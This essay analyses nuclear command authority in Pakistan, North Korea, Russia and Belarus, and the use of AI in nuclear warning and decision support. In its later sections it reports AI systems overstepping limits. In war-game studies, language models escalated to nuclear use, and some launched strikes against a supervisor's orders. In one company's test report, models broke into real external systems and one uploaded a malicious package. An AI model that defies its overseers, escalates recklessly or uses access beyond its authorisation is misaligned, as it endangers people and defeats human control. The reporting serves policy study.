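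Akhtar worries that such rumours, along with faked images, could push leaders to escalate. She wants the two countries to set up channels for checking facts during a crisis. The fighting in May killed almost 70 people and was the worst in nearly three decades, but the political scientist Christopher Clary, whom Kristensen and colleagues quote, found less open nuclear signalling than in many earlier crises.

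In August 2025 Pakistan announced an Army Rocket Force Command for its conventional missiles. Akhtar expects a separate command to distinguish conventional from nuclear forces more clearly. This may help Pakistan's own officers, who will know which chain of command they belong to, but it will help India less, because a radar operator who detects a missile cannot tell which headquarters controls the launcher.

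### The 27th Amendment

Pakistan's parliament changed the senior military posts in this system in November 2025. The 27th Amendment to the constitution abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs of staff, which dated from 1976 and was open to officers from all three services. It made the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, chief of defence forces as well. It also created the post of commander of a new National Strategic Command, whom the prime minister appoints from the army on Munir's recommendation.

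The Wire argues that Munir now has sole control of the arsenal and no longer needs anyone else's agreement for a nuclear decision. It says that the new command replaces the National Command Authority and that the Strategic Plans Division answers to him. It compares him to Kim Jong Un. It also reports that Munir said at a dinner in Florida in August 2025 that if Pakistan believed it was "going down", it would take half the world with it.

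On the other reading, the prime minister's authority is unchanged. A 2010 law made the prime minister chair of the National Command Authority, and the amendment's clause on the new command covers who appoints its commander, not who may order a nuclear strike. On this view, the National Strategic Command takes over the joint chairman's role in managing the forces, and a launch would still need a decision from the Authority.

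The second reading is more convincing as an account of formal authority. The Wire's article is openly hostile to Munir and contradicts itself, saying both that he heads the new command and that the prime minister appoints its head. But its argument about practical power is harder to dismiss. The army chief now in effect chooses the officer who runs the nuclear forces, and there is no joint chairman alongside him. A prime minister could legally refuse a launch, but would depend on officers who owe their posts to Munir. The Wire itself acknowledges that almost nothing is publicly known about whether the amendment affected the locks or the rule that several people must act together.

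Both readings could mislead India in a crisis. If Indian leaders believe that Munir decides alone, they may ignore a sincere assurance from the prime minister. If they believe that the prime minister is fully in charge, they may trust an assurance that he cannot enforce.

### North Korea's three texts

North Korea publishes more about authority over its nuclear weapons than Pakistan does. It has set out its rules three times since 2013, but all of this information comes from a government that can change the rules at will.

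| Text | Who may order nuclear use | If Kim cannot give the order |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 law | The Supreme Commander of the army, by a "final order" | No provision |
| 2022 law | The president of State Affairs, with help from a command organisation whose members he appoints | A strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance |
| 2026 constitution | The chairman of the State Affairs Commission, who is also Supreme Commander | No automatic strike in the article on command, but the chairman may delegate authority to the state nuclear command organisation |

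Kim Jong Un holds all of these titles. North Korea's 2013 law allowed nuclear use only to repel or retaliate against an attack by a hostile nuclear state. *The Kim Jong-un Regime's "Byungjin" (Parallel Development) Policy* (Cheon, 2013) goes through the law article by article. If an enemy had killed Kim before he gave the "final order", the law as written would have left nobody entitled to give it.

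The 2022 law dealt with that weakness. Davenport (2022), in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, notes that the automatic strike was new, and that the law also allowed North Korea to fire first if it judged an attack on important targets to be "on the horizon". Kim would not have to be dead for the automatic strike to apply, because the law requires only that an enemy attack put the command system "in danger".

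It is less clear how automatic the strike would be. APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, a commentary for a network of Asia-Pacific security specialists, expects North Korea to try to build something like the Soviet Perimeter system in the long run. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* notes that the same law has the command organisation assist Kim in the "whole course" from decision to execution, which implies that people would still be involved. It concludes that the most likely arrangement is an order written in advance that surviving officials would pass on without review. Human involvement matters because North Korea's early-warning equipment is weak. If a cable failed during a conventional war, an official might at least ask why before sending the order.

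### What the press reported in May 2026

In early May 2026 South Korea's Unification Ministry released a revised North Korean constitution. Soon afterwards several outlets reported that it required a nuclear strike if anyone killed Kim. IBTimes UK's *Launch to Whom?* called the policy new and quoted a "revised Article 3", under which "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" if enemy attacks endanger the command system.

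That sentence is more than three years older than the constitution. Lincoln Daily News' *Analysis-Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law*, a Reuters report from September 2022, quotes almost the same words from North Korean state media. IBTimes UK's *North Korea Vows Immediate Nuclear Strike On Assassination Of Kim Jong Un* attributes the sentence to Article 3 of the nuclear policy law, though it too later describes a constitutional "dead hand". The assembly may have re-enacted the law in March, but the sentence would still date from 2022.

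North Korea itself put the constitution online on 11 November 2026. Under Article 89, the chairman commands the nuclear forces and "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state nuclear command organisation, according to the English version in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026). That version of the article does not mention automatic retaliation. Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea unveils revised constitution reflecting 'two hostile states' policy* describes the same two powers in the November text.

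The November text differs slightly from the May text. The Korea Times' *North Korea posts revised constitution online on propaganda website* (2026) reports small additions about how the Cabinet makes decisions, whereas Korea JoongAng Daily reports omissions from the articles on the Cabinet and on lay judges. Their accounts of the Cabinet changes conflict, but neither newspaper reports a change to the nuclear article.

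Cole (2026), in *North Korea drops new constitution*, writes that the revision increases Kim's powers over the nuclear forces. It could add little to his power to order a strike, because the 2022 law had already given him "all decisive powers". But the constitution now names the nuclear forces separately, where the 2023 version spoke only of "all armed forces". It also lets Kim delegate the authority to use them to the command organisation, which could only assist him under the 2022 law.

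Specialists disagree about how much this matters. The Institute for the Study of War says this is the first time North Korea has mentioned delegating nuclear authority and thinks the country may be decentralising its command. Its analysis says at one point that Kim "should" delegate, but its own translation says "may", and the other accounts also describe delegation as optional. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says it is highly probable that nothing has changed in practice, because the 2022 law already provided for passing on authority.

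That is a lot to read into the 2022 law. In its earlier article, 38 North found no sign in the law that Kim meant to hand launch authority to a successor, and APLN warned against inferring delegation or predelegation from it. The 2026 commentary may still be right that secret war plans included delegation for years. If so, the constitution made public a part of North Korean command that foreign governments had previously had to guess at. The commentary also says that Kim may delegate authority for a "counterstrike", but the translated constitutional article refers to using nuclear forces without that limit.

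### Four ways to pass on the order

*North Korean Nuclear Command and Control* (Smith and Bernstein, 2022), published a month before the 2022 law, examines how Kim might keep his arsenal usable after his death. It draws on interviews with more than 20 specialists and describes four basic models.

| Model | How it would work | What an attacker would face |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Kim prepares an order, which goes out if he fears that an attack is about to remove him | A single target whose death might prevent a launch or set one off |
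| Devolved | A named successor takes over from a separate command post | At least two leaders to find, but also someone who could agree to a ceasefire |
| Delegated | Kim decides on nuclear use, then lets officers choose how to carry it out | A strong reason to strike before the handover and much less to gain afterwards |
| Predelegated | Officers may fire under stated conditions, such as losing contact with Kim | The risk that killing Kim or cutting his communications would itself permit a launch |

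The automatic model suits a dictator who trusts nobody. Kim would probably keep warheads and missiles apart under separate organisations, and an attacker could hope to see them being assembled or to bomb the storage sites first. But the attacker would not know whether Kim planned to fire early, before he lost his weapons, or late, once he no longer expected to survive.

Devolution would be the hardest option for Kim to accept, because a named heir is a potential rival. Most of the specialists thought he would choose his sister, Kim Yo Jong. The arrangement could not stay secret for long, since officers would have to know in advance whose orders to obey. Smith and Bernstein suggest that the United States and South Korea could then offer the heir a safe way out in return for not firing. They would need to know who the heir was and be able to reach that person during a war.

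Delegation depends on good timing. Kim could wait too long and die before handing over launch authority, or hand it over too soon and lose the ability to stop a war he might have survived. Predelegation avoids the first problem but makes the second worse. An attacker could broadcast promises of leniency to officers who held their fire, but Smith and Bernstein doubt that American leaders would trust an officer's reply enough to refrain from attacking his missiles.

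Smith and Bernstein also describe a hybrid, in which front-line units receive conditional authority over short-range weapons while Kim alone controls the long-range ones. This would be especially awkward for an attacker, because strikes on conventional short-range missiles could hit nuclear ones by mistake, and the officers in charge of those might already have permission to fire. Smith and Bernstein suggest that a predelegated or hybrid system built for fighting a nuclear war would be the worst of these possibilities for Washington and Seoul, which would probably prefer an automatic system that Kim meant to use only as a last resort.

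The 2022 law is closest to the automatic model. Article 89 is compatible with the other three. It would be delegation if Kim must first decide on nuclear use and predelegation if he can give permission in advance, but the article does not specify which. If he arranged for the command organisation to take over only after his death, it would work much like devolution to a committee. The published wording also does not specify whether he could take the authority back. An American planner has to allow for the possibility that Kim has already handed over this authority without telling anyone abroad.

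### The lesson of Iran

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. North Korea's assembly amended its constitution on 23 March. IBTimes UK quoted Andrei Lankov, a historian of North Korea in Seoul, as saying that the leaders in Pyongyang had seen how efficiently the attackers eliminated most of Iran's leadership and "must now be terrified".

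The dates make a connection plausible, but there is no direct evidence that the Iranian case led to Article 89. An attack that removed a head of state and many of his colleagues at once would show Kim that any system dependent on one man is weak and that a successor in the same building offers no protection. However, 38 North believes the text combines amendments from several sessions since 2021, so officials may have drafted the clause before the war. North Korea had already adopted its automatic-strike rule in 2022, when its main worry was South Korea's plan to attack the North's leadership in a war, so the Iranian case probably made an existing fear more urgent.

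North Korea, unlike Iran, already had nuclear weapons. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, estimates that it had 60 to 100 by July 2026 and could make enough material for another 7 to 18 a year. North Korean troops have rehearsed tactical nuclear strikes on South Korean ports, airfields and command posts. Han takes these exercises as evidence of advanced skill in authenticating orders and handling weapons in wartime, but they are better evidence that North Korea practises these tasks than that it could do them under bombardment.

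The pressure to delegate launch authority will grow as North Korea's arsenal grows and spreads out. The Institute for the Study of War notes that mobile launchers hiding in remote areas could lose contact with headquarters and so take no part in a retaliation. But Kim has a reason not to delegate, because he distrusts his generals and has replaced them far more often than his father or grandfather did. The constitution lets him delegate but does not force him to decide either way.

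### Russia's stored warheads

Arceneaux classifies Russia's control as conditional, which means that early in a crisis commanders would receive the ability to fire. This describes the tactical weapons better than the long-range missiles, which stand ready in peacetime behind codes that the General Staff holds. In January 2025 Russia had 1,718 deployed warheads and 2,591 in storage, according to figures Akhtar reprints from SIPRI, a Swedish research institute. The stored warheads include the tactical ones, which a special directorate of the defence ministry guards separately from the missile and air units that would fire them. In *Lock them Up*, Podvig and Serrat (2017) counted about 12 national storage sites and 35 smaller ones at military bases.

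Moving warheads out of these storage sites would give front-line commanders the capability to use them, and Western governments have watched for such a move throughout the war in Ukraine. But if they saw trucks leaving a depot, they would not know from that alone whether President Vladimir Putin had decided to use a weapon, wanted to frighten Kyiv and its allies, feared an attack on the depot, or was holding a drill. In May 2024 Russian troops in the south practised collecting training warheads, fitting them to Iskander missiles and driving to launch positions. Russia had announced the exercise two weeks earlier, which made a misunderstanding less likely, but an announced exercise would also be good cover for a real deployment.

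On 27 February 2022, three days after the invasion of Ukraine began, Putin ordered his deterrent forces onto a "special regime of combat duty", a phrase that specialists did not recognise. Pavel Podvig, a leading expert on the Russian arsenal, thought Putin might have issued the preliminary command that connects the launch network. But the next day the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, reported only that command posts had taken on extra staff, and American officials saw no unusual movement of weapons, so the order may have done little more than increase staffing.

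In November 2022 the New York Times reported that senior Russian officers had discussed when and how to use a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine, and that Putin had not taken part. American officials were alarmed but again saw no sign that anyone was moving warheads. Officers in every nuclear state plan for nuclear use, so a discussion without the president does not show that they meant to act without him. The storage sites matter because the officers could not fire the warheads while the weapons were kept there.

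Nuclear weapons in storage can still be at risk. When the Wagner mercenary group mutinied in June 2023, Reuters reported that some of its fighters had driven towards a nuclear depot in the Voronezh region. Ukraine's head of military intelligence, Kyrylo Budanov, said they had reached it and found the doors closed. The White House could not confirm his account, and Budanov had an interest in making Russia's control look weak. Even if he was right, the fighters would still have needed to get inside and then arm and fire a weapon.

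### Who controls the weapons in Belarus?

In March 2023 Putin announced that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus and keep control of them, as the United States does with its bombs in Europe. Shoigu repeated in Minsk that May that Russia alone would decide on their use. But in June the Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, said that he would not hesitate to use the weapons if Belarus came under attack. In October 2024 he told the BBC that Putin would never use the weapons there without his consent.

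The first claim suggests that Lukashenko could order a strike, while the second suggests only that he could veto one. Russia's published nuclear doctrine, which Putin revised in November 2024, supports neither. It extends Russian nuclear protection to Belarus but reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the Russian president. No public evidence shows that Belarusian officers hold a code or a key. Moscow also refused its Warsaw Pact allies any such role. Most likely, Belarus supplies aircraft and launchers while Russian troops guard any warheads.

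It is not certain that Russian nuclear warheads are in Belarus. Lukashenko has said that the country has dozens. Researchers at the Federation of American Scientists have used satellite images to follow the construction of a likely depot near Asipovichy, but such images cannot show what is inside the bunkers.

By 2026 the same doubt applied to a second weapon, the Oreshnik, a longer-range missile that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. In December 2024 Lukashenko asked Putin for the missile and wanted Belarus to choose its targets. Putin replied that the missiles would belong to Russia's strategic forces but that Minsk could select the targets. Russia put the system on duty in Belarus in December 2025. Putin's offer did not give Minsk the power to order a launch, but it made the division of authority less clear than Shoigu had described it. If an Oreshnik struck Poland or Lithuania,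 NATO would have good grounds to hold Moscow responsible, but would find it harder to judge whether Putin had picked the target, approved Lukashenko's choice or lost control of the decision.

The table sets out where the three states stood in 2026.

| State | Stated authority | Likely capability | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | The National Command Authority, with the prime minister in the chair | The Strategic Plans Division and the strategic forces, with Nasr units able to fire once they receive assembled warheads and any codes | Whether the prime minister could overrule the army chief, and how early front-line units would receive the means to fire |
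| North Korea | Kim Jong Un, who may delegate to the state nuclear command organisation | Missile units that rehearse nuclear strikes, though it is unclear who holds the warheads in peacetime | Whether Kim has already delegated, and what would count as danger to the command system |
| Russia | The president | The General Staff for long-range missiles, and front-line units only after the depots release tactical warheads | What a movement of warheads would mean, and whether Lukashenko has any real say over weapons in Belarus |

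## AI in nuclear command and the promise of human control

North Korea's nuclear law provides for a strike to be launched "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers its command system. By contrast, seven of the other eight nuclear states have declared that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, however their forces use artificial intelligence (AI). Most of these declarations concern the moment a leader gives the order. Armed forces are mainly using AI before that moment, when it can affect what the leader believes and how long the leader has to think.

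### From the sensor to the launch order

American early-warning systems already detect and track possible missiles partly by machine, and human operators interpret the results. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes two projects that would go further. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for a tool that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and flag connections that analysts might miss. There is no public evidence that either project yet feeds into the warning a president would receive.

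US Strategic Command describes its use of AI only in broad terms. Its commander, Richard Correll, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and help it interpret vast streams of data. In October 2024, the commander at the time said AI gave "decision advantage" and could help integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes both statements.

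The analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp describe a more modest role for AI. They told War on the Rocks in 2026 that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as intelligence analysis, planning and office work. The only nuclear use they mentioned was in the cybersecurity of command systems. Both accounts can be true, since a headquarters can rely on AI every day to sort data without using it in the launch procedure. But Correll's wording leaves open whether "integral" also covers the intelligence on which nuclear plans rest.

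A 2022 Pentagon strategy would link sensors and commanders across all the armed services, with AI helping to interpret the incoming data. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to bring nuclear command into this network. Kimball fears that a cyberattack on conventional systems would then look like an attack on the nuclear deterrent. Acton had a similar fear about attacks on shared satellites and radars. Kimball adds that misconfigured software meant for conventional operations could lead to accidental nuclear use.

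There is even less evidence that AI is used to advise leaders. Kimball warns that a president short of time could receive a list of responses generated by algorithms, and that some advocates of AI would welcome this. No public source shows that such a list has replaced the book of prepared strike options, and no government admits to letting software decide whether to launch. The closest precedent is the Soviet Perimeter system, whose duty crew could apparently still decline to launch.

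More is known about how Strategic Command tests the last step, transmission. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a June 2020 instruction that requires the armed services to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid order and carry it out in time. The radio link between command aircraft and missile silos counts as fully satisfactory at 99% connectivity and as unacceptable below 96%. These tests measure the "always" half of the always/never dilemma. They start from a valid order, so they do not test whether that order was based on a sound warning.

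Hayes argues that a network containing AI would have to be assessed on further measures, including the reliability of the algorithms, and that it is unclear how Strategic Command would do this. General John Hyten, then its head, had difficulty explaining the performance of even the present network. He told Congress in 2019 that he had not lost contact with the nuclear force once in 27 months, then said of this record, "I really can't effectively explain that to you."

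### What governments have promised

The American promise of human control over nuclear weapons began as a minor addition to the Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022. In 2021 a national commission on AI had recommended that states affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, then at the White House, suggested that the government rule out AI for such decisions. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, he recalls that defence officials found the idea strange and asked, "Why would anyone do that?" He thinks the promise went into the review almost because they had bigger matters to argue about.

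The other governments' statements vary in wording and weight. The table follows the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet last reviewed in July 2026.

| State | Commitment | Date and form |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions | Policy review, October 2022; repeated in a national report, May 2026 |
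| Britain | "Human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 |
| France | "Human control and involvement" for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Joint paper with the United States and Britain, August 2022; cited again in 2026 |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons; "all relevant weapons systems" under human control | Meeting with the American president, November 2024; white paper, November 2025 |
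| Russia | Human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" (unofficial translation) | National report, 2026 |
| India | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 |
| Pakistan | Support for "meaningful human control" over decisions on use | Submission to the United Nations |
| Israel, North Korea | None listed | |

The American provision is the only one in the factsheet that a legislature has enacted. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not weaken the rule that there must be "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. A new administration can drop a policy review more easily than a statute, but the statute's requirement of human action covers only the execution of a decision. The 2022 review goes further by promising to keep a human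 in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. Read strictly, "informing" would also cover warning and advice.

It is unclear what a human "in the loop" of a warning system would do. The Pentagon's 2012 definition describes a weapon that can attack a target only after a human operator selects the target and authorises the attack. With a human "on the loop", the weapon can act without approval, but the operator can stop it. Both ideas suit a missile battery better than a program that discards thousands of radar tracks before anyone sees them. An officer who watches the program's output might count as in the loop without being able to check any of its work.

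Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower statement on 16 November 2024, when they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in Biden's White House, told ChinaTalk that the same sentence appeared in both governments' accounts of the meeting. He said this was rare enough to count as a win, but "I wouldn't call it an agreement." The statement is not a treaty, has no means of checking compliance, and doesn't mention warning or advice.

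The UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) has the widest scope. It demanded human control and oversight over the whole of nuclear command, control and communications. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and according to RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus*, every nuclear-weapon state opposed this one or abstained. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the text on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions, and Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States voted against it. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions.

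Britain and France withheld their votes from a resolution that mentions their own promise with approval. The United States opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general, saying it risked leading to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology. That is an objection to outside supervision, which a government can hold while intending to keep its own promise. Little had changed a year later. On 4 December 2026, at a conference that all nine nuclear states boycotted, the 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on those states to ensure human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026).

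Other efforts to secure human control have met setbacks. A 2023 draft of an American declaration on military AI included the promise of human control over nuclear weapons, but Kimball points out that the published version omits it. In comments to the United Nations in December 2024, Russia opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the phrase has no clear legal definition. The objection serves Russia's interests, but it has some merit, as the problems with the phrase "in the loop" show.

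Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that every nuclear state would keep such a promise. They think automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are falling further behind, with Perimeter as a precedent. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) found in survey experiments that automated systems may make nuclear threats more credible because they reduce human control. This is close to Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance", and it gives a government a motive to claim less control than it has.

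### Ten minutes and three options

Suppose a country is already fighting a conventional war when its sensors detect what may be incoming missiles. Its leader has ten minutes to decide. Software has merged the data, removed the tracks it classed as false and ranked three responses, all of them nuclear strikes. Only the leader can give the order, so the government is keeping nearly every promise in the table. The British, French and American promises about "informing" a decision are possible exceptions, though having an officer monitor the software might satisfy those too. Whether the leader has effective control depends on their information, time, competence and practical power to refuse.

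The software may well improve the information. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 tense nights bring one real attack, which the sensors catch, and 20 false alarms. Each alarm then has about a 5% chance of being real. If the software removes nine in ten of the false alarms and never discards a real attack, the chance rises to 33%. Two alarms in three would still be false, but officers who had watched false alarms almost disappear might treat the next alarm as certain.

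The leader also cannot see which readings the software discarded. If one of them pointed to a faulty sensor, the leader loses the best argument for waiting. Agahi adds that software may be good at detecting a launch but lack the political and military context to judge whether the launch is a threat.

Faster processing could give the leader more time to decide, perhaps eight of the ten minutes instead of four, which would be enough to wait for a reading from a second kind of sensor or to call the other capital. But the leader would lose the extra minutes if military planners used them to speed up the launch, and an enemy with similar tools may strike with less warning. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative article *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams asks what human control would mean if AI had shortened decisions so much that people needed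 AI just to keep up.

A competent leader would know how this software tends to go wrong, but few heads of government are likely to have learned that, and ten minutes is too little time to learn it. Kimball warns of automation bias, the tendency of people under stress to trust a computer's advice over their own judgement. He adds in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that AI systems often project confidence when they are wrong. An adviser who knew the software's weaknesses could make up for the leader's inexperience, but only if that adviser was on the call.

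The leader has full legal power to refuse. In practice, refusing means rejecting all three options, with no alternative prepared, in front of officers who have seen the same ranking. A fourth option, to wait for confirmation and move the leadership to safety, would make refusal much easier, but whoever designed the menu decided whether to include it.

This leader therefore has authority and may have enough time, but the information is hard to check and the leader has less power to refuse than it seems. Engineers and officers made much of the judgement about what counts as an attack months earlier, when they set the software's thresholds. Eisenhower also settled such questions before the crisis through his instructions to his commanders, but they at least knew that they had a judgement to make.

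### Simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes games in which large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, played national leaders. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2) played 21 games with 329 turns in all. Each model played each of the other two six times and a copy of itself once. Both sides moved at the same time on every turn. Each announced an intention and then chose an action from a 30-step ladder that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announced intention.

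| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of other features of those scenarios. Even so, a model's restraint in a test without a deadline may be a poor guide to how it would advise a leader with ten minutes left to decide.

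Payne also built unintended escalation into the rules. The program occasionally replaced a player's move with a more violent one, to represent a technical failure, a garbled message or an unauthorised act, and only that player knew this had happened. According to Payne's main text, both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began this way. The model had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the accident rule raised both moves to the top of the escalation ladder.

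According to several of the paper's footnotes, however, GPT-5.2 itself chose all-out war in these moves. The main text is probably right, because the model described one of the moves as strikes "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater", which fits a choice smaller than all-out war. The rival model saw only the action, and nothing in it would have shown that it was an accident.

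The opposite mistake also occurred. Once a game reached the nuclear level, Claude often did more than it had announced. Payne reads this as a deliberate strategy, but GPT-5.2 attributed it to poor self-control and suggested that its opponent might be unable to "reliably control their own escalation pathway". A government that made the same mistake would excuse an attack that the other leader had ordered.

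No model in the tournament chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest move any model made was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Kennedy and Khrushchev ended the Cuban missile crisis with concessions on both sides, including the removal of American missiles from Turkey. If a model like those in the tournament listed the leader's options in the ten-minute case, the list might not include a concession.

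Payne summarises a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that put AI models and national security experts through the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed and could not allow for meaningful differences between opponents. The last weakness matters for unintended escalation because a player who treats all opponents alike will struggle to tell a careless one from a hostile one.

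Fujimoto and Benz describe two further experiments. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models act as the leaders of simulated countries. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. Violent moves were less common than peaceful ones, but most of the models occasionally made an extreme one. The escalation resulted from the models' own choices, not from an accident. In 2025, Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models. Some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not eliminate the problem. In the terms used for the Cold War cases, those models had the capability to fire but not the authority.

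These games are good evidence of how particular models behave under particular instructions, but weak evidence about governments, none of which has said it would let a language model choose its moves. The models faced no real consequences, and Payne's rules made every game end with a winner, which may have discouraged compromise. In practice, a human could also ignore a model's advice. The results give the military a reason to test any model it uses for advice in scenarios that include deadlines and accidents, and to check which options the model leaves out.

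### Better warning and more time

McGuire says it is "profoundly wrong" to take the American promise to mean "no AI in NC3". He thinks AI belongs throughout the command system, and would help most in early warning and detection, as long as only the president can order a launch. This is a serious argument, because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. Agahi describes software that could compare the heat of a suspected launch with the signatures of known missiles, or detect a broken sensor from its odd readings. Either check could resolve a doubt before the call to the president began.

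Rendall and colleagues add that AI might be less prone to the emotions and mental shortcuts that distort human decisions. A system that showed how often lone reconnaissance flights had not been followed by an attack might have helped the tired Soviet officers who shot down the U-2 over Cuba. It might also have made things worse if its designers had trained it, as the officers had been trained, to treat every reconnaissance plane as a sign that bombers would follow.

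AI probably helps most where a mistake is easy to catch. A technician can inspect a sensor that a program flags as broken, but a leader has no comparable way to check a program's estimate of an enemy's intentions. Another difficulty is that engineers have plenty of data on test launches and false tracks but none on a real nuclear attack.

Scharre and Depp have held since 2024 that AI in nuclear operations brings both opportunities and risks. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, published in War on the Rocks, they urged Washington to seek agreements with other nuclear powers on AI in command systems and on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed vehicles. Such vehicles would have no one aboard to question an order, as the special officer on the submarine B-130 did. In their 2026 reassessment, they considered China's statement a valuable first step and overall progress modest.

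### Fail-safe reviews and firebreaks

A fail-safe review is a periodic, broad and independent check of whether nuclear forces and the systems around them are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Williams wants every nuclear state to carry out reviews that take account of AI. She argues that AI weakens earlier reviews' assumptions that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. Developers of advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officers don't understand AI, so neither group could carry out such a review alone.

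Such a review could address the weaknesses of the ten-minute case by running past false alarms through the software, examining what it discarded, checking whether the menu of options included waiting, and timing how long a leader really had. The main limitation is that software changes faster than hardware, so a review every few years might certify a version no longer in use.

Kimball wants "firebreaks" that block any step towards nuclear use without human approval, including a physical separation between AI used for warning and the systems that can launch. Separation would protect well against a program that launched by itself, but it would do little in the ten-minute case, where the software influences the leader who decides whether to launch. Two of his other proposals look more useful in that case. One would forbid AI-assisted software from selecting nuclear targets. The other would move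 away from plans that call for prompt retaliation, which would give the leader more than ten minutes.

A state could adopt all of this and still be unable to prove it to a rival. Fujimoto and Benz note that inspectors under a Cold War missile treaty measured neutron emissions to tell banned missiles from permitted ones that looked the same from outside. No instrument can do the same for a command system, where a few settings may determine whether AI advises or decides. Kimball suggests that nuclear states report regularly on the AI tools they use to a standing group of governmental experts, and that independent auditors check their practices. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) also calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. But detailed reports on a command system would help an enemy who wanted to attack it,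 which is one reason governments have so far offered each other only one-sentence statements.

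## Mistaken beliefs about who controls military AI

Armed forces use AI much more freely in conventional war than in nuclear command. Software helps them choose targets and steers boats and aircraft that may have to act after losing contact with their operators. As a result, a state may believe its own people control a system when they do not, and an opponent may believe a person ordered something the system did by itself.

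Suppose a state uses uncrewed patrol vessels to blockade a rival's port. The navy minister has told the cabinet that a duty officer approves every shot. In practice, the officer has ten seconds to veto a shot that the software proposes, and when the radio link fails, the vessel follows its standing rules without human oversight. One night the rival jams the link. A coastguard boat fires a flare, the software mistakes the flash for gunfire, and the vessel sinks the boat, killing eight people.

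The navy had the authority to order the shot, but while the link was down, only the software had the capability to fire or hold fire. The minister did not know this and so overestimated the navy's control. The rival's president would misjudge the other government's intent by concluding that it had decided to start killing.

A minister who wrongly believes that an officer approved the shot may defend it in public, and the rival's president may then take that defense as confirmation of an order that nobody gave. In a similar case in 1962, Malinovsky reproached Pliyev for shooting down a plane, though Pliyev had not ordered the attack.

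### When a state overrates its own control

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a mistake of this kind in its own tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which the company published in September 2026, covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

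Anthropic blamed the models' behavior as well as the configuration. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. CNN and The Indian Express reported that models from Meta and Google had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

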